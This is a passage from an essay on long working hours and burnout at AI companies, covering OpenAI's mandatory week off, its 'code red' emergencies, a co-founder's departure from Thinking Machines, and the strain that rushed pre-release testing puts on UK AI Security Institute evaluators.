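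Several researchers had told the Wall Street Journal that they worked long hours by choice. Lambert doubted that choice fully explained it, since the best of them felt they would fall behind if they stopped. One of his readers, a PhD student, read the essay on a Saturday night after a day of catching up on research for an internship. Nobody was forcing the student to work, but the student felt that anyone not "all in" would be left out of interesting projects. An employer can't fix this by telling people they are free to go home, because each person who leaves early still worries about falling behind those who stay.

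Lambert thought a team that loves its work can find very long hours easy, as he had when he trained 20 hours a week alongside his studies. But he had a coach then, and the season ended. He thought AI progress was "a long-haul now" and expected people to keep working on it after reaching human-level AI. Researchers who expect AI to take over their work in 2027 would disagree, and might treat a final two-year push as a season.

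### A week off, and repeated emergencies

OpenAI gave its staff a compulsory week off in mid-2025, when many had been working up to 80 hours a week. Closing the whole company has an advantage over offering more holiday because nobody falls behind colleagues who are also away. But according to Futurism, OpenAI was trying to stop staff leaving for Meta, which had hired at least eight of its researchers in the previous week. In a memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the departures to a burglary at home. Firstpost reported that executives would keep working through the break.

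Gizmodo wrote that Meta's offers had undermined an old understanding at OpenAI that the mission would make up for hard work and long hours. A week off can help tired employees whatever the reason for it, but it has little effect on their annual hours. For someone who works 80 hours a week, one free week in 52 lowers the average to about 78.5. Taking every Sunday off would reduce hours far more, but it would require the company to change its deadlines.

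OpenAI has also had a formal way of declaring emergencies, called a "code red", in which leaders tell employees to drop less important tasks and concentrate on one goal. Sam Altman declared one in December 2025, two weeks after Google released a widely praised model. Chen said the company had done so before, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

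A code red could reduce strain if the dropped tasks are cancelled, not postponed. An engineer with five projects might get to work on only one for a month, with everyone's permission to ignore the rest. But if the other four are waiting at the end, the engineer will have to make up the time the following month. Ben Hoffman's test for the Sabbath could help distinguish an emergency from routine. One code red in three years is an emergency, but several a year are part of the company's normal schedule. OpenAI could make the difference clearer by announcing an end date each time and giving people days off afterwards.

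Some people deal with the strain by changing jobs. In the summer of 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the AI company Thinking Machines within a year, saying that the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Within days she was reported to be returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A co-founder has to raise money, recruit people and settle disputes as well as do research, so a narrower job could still be easier for her, even at a famously intense company.

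The companies' pace also affects safety workers elsewhere. Besides the absences at the UK's AI Security Institute, some staff there had reportedly received professional counselling. Four people familiar with the matter mentioned the intense testing before each new model's release and how quickly AI was improving and spreading. Counselling may help an evaluator cope with both, but the institute doesn't decide when companies release their models. If a company gives the institute two weeks to test a model that needs four weeks of work, the institute's managers can assign twice as many people, test less, or ask existing staff to work twice as hard. An agreement that gave evaluators the full four weeks could do more for their health than anything on Hazell's list, but AI companies would have to accept later releases.
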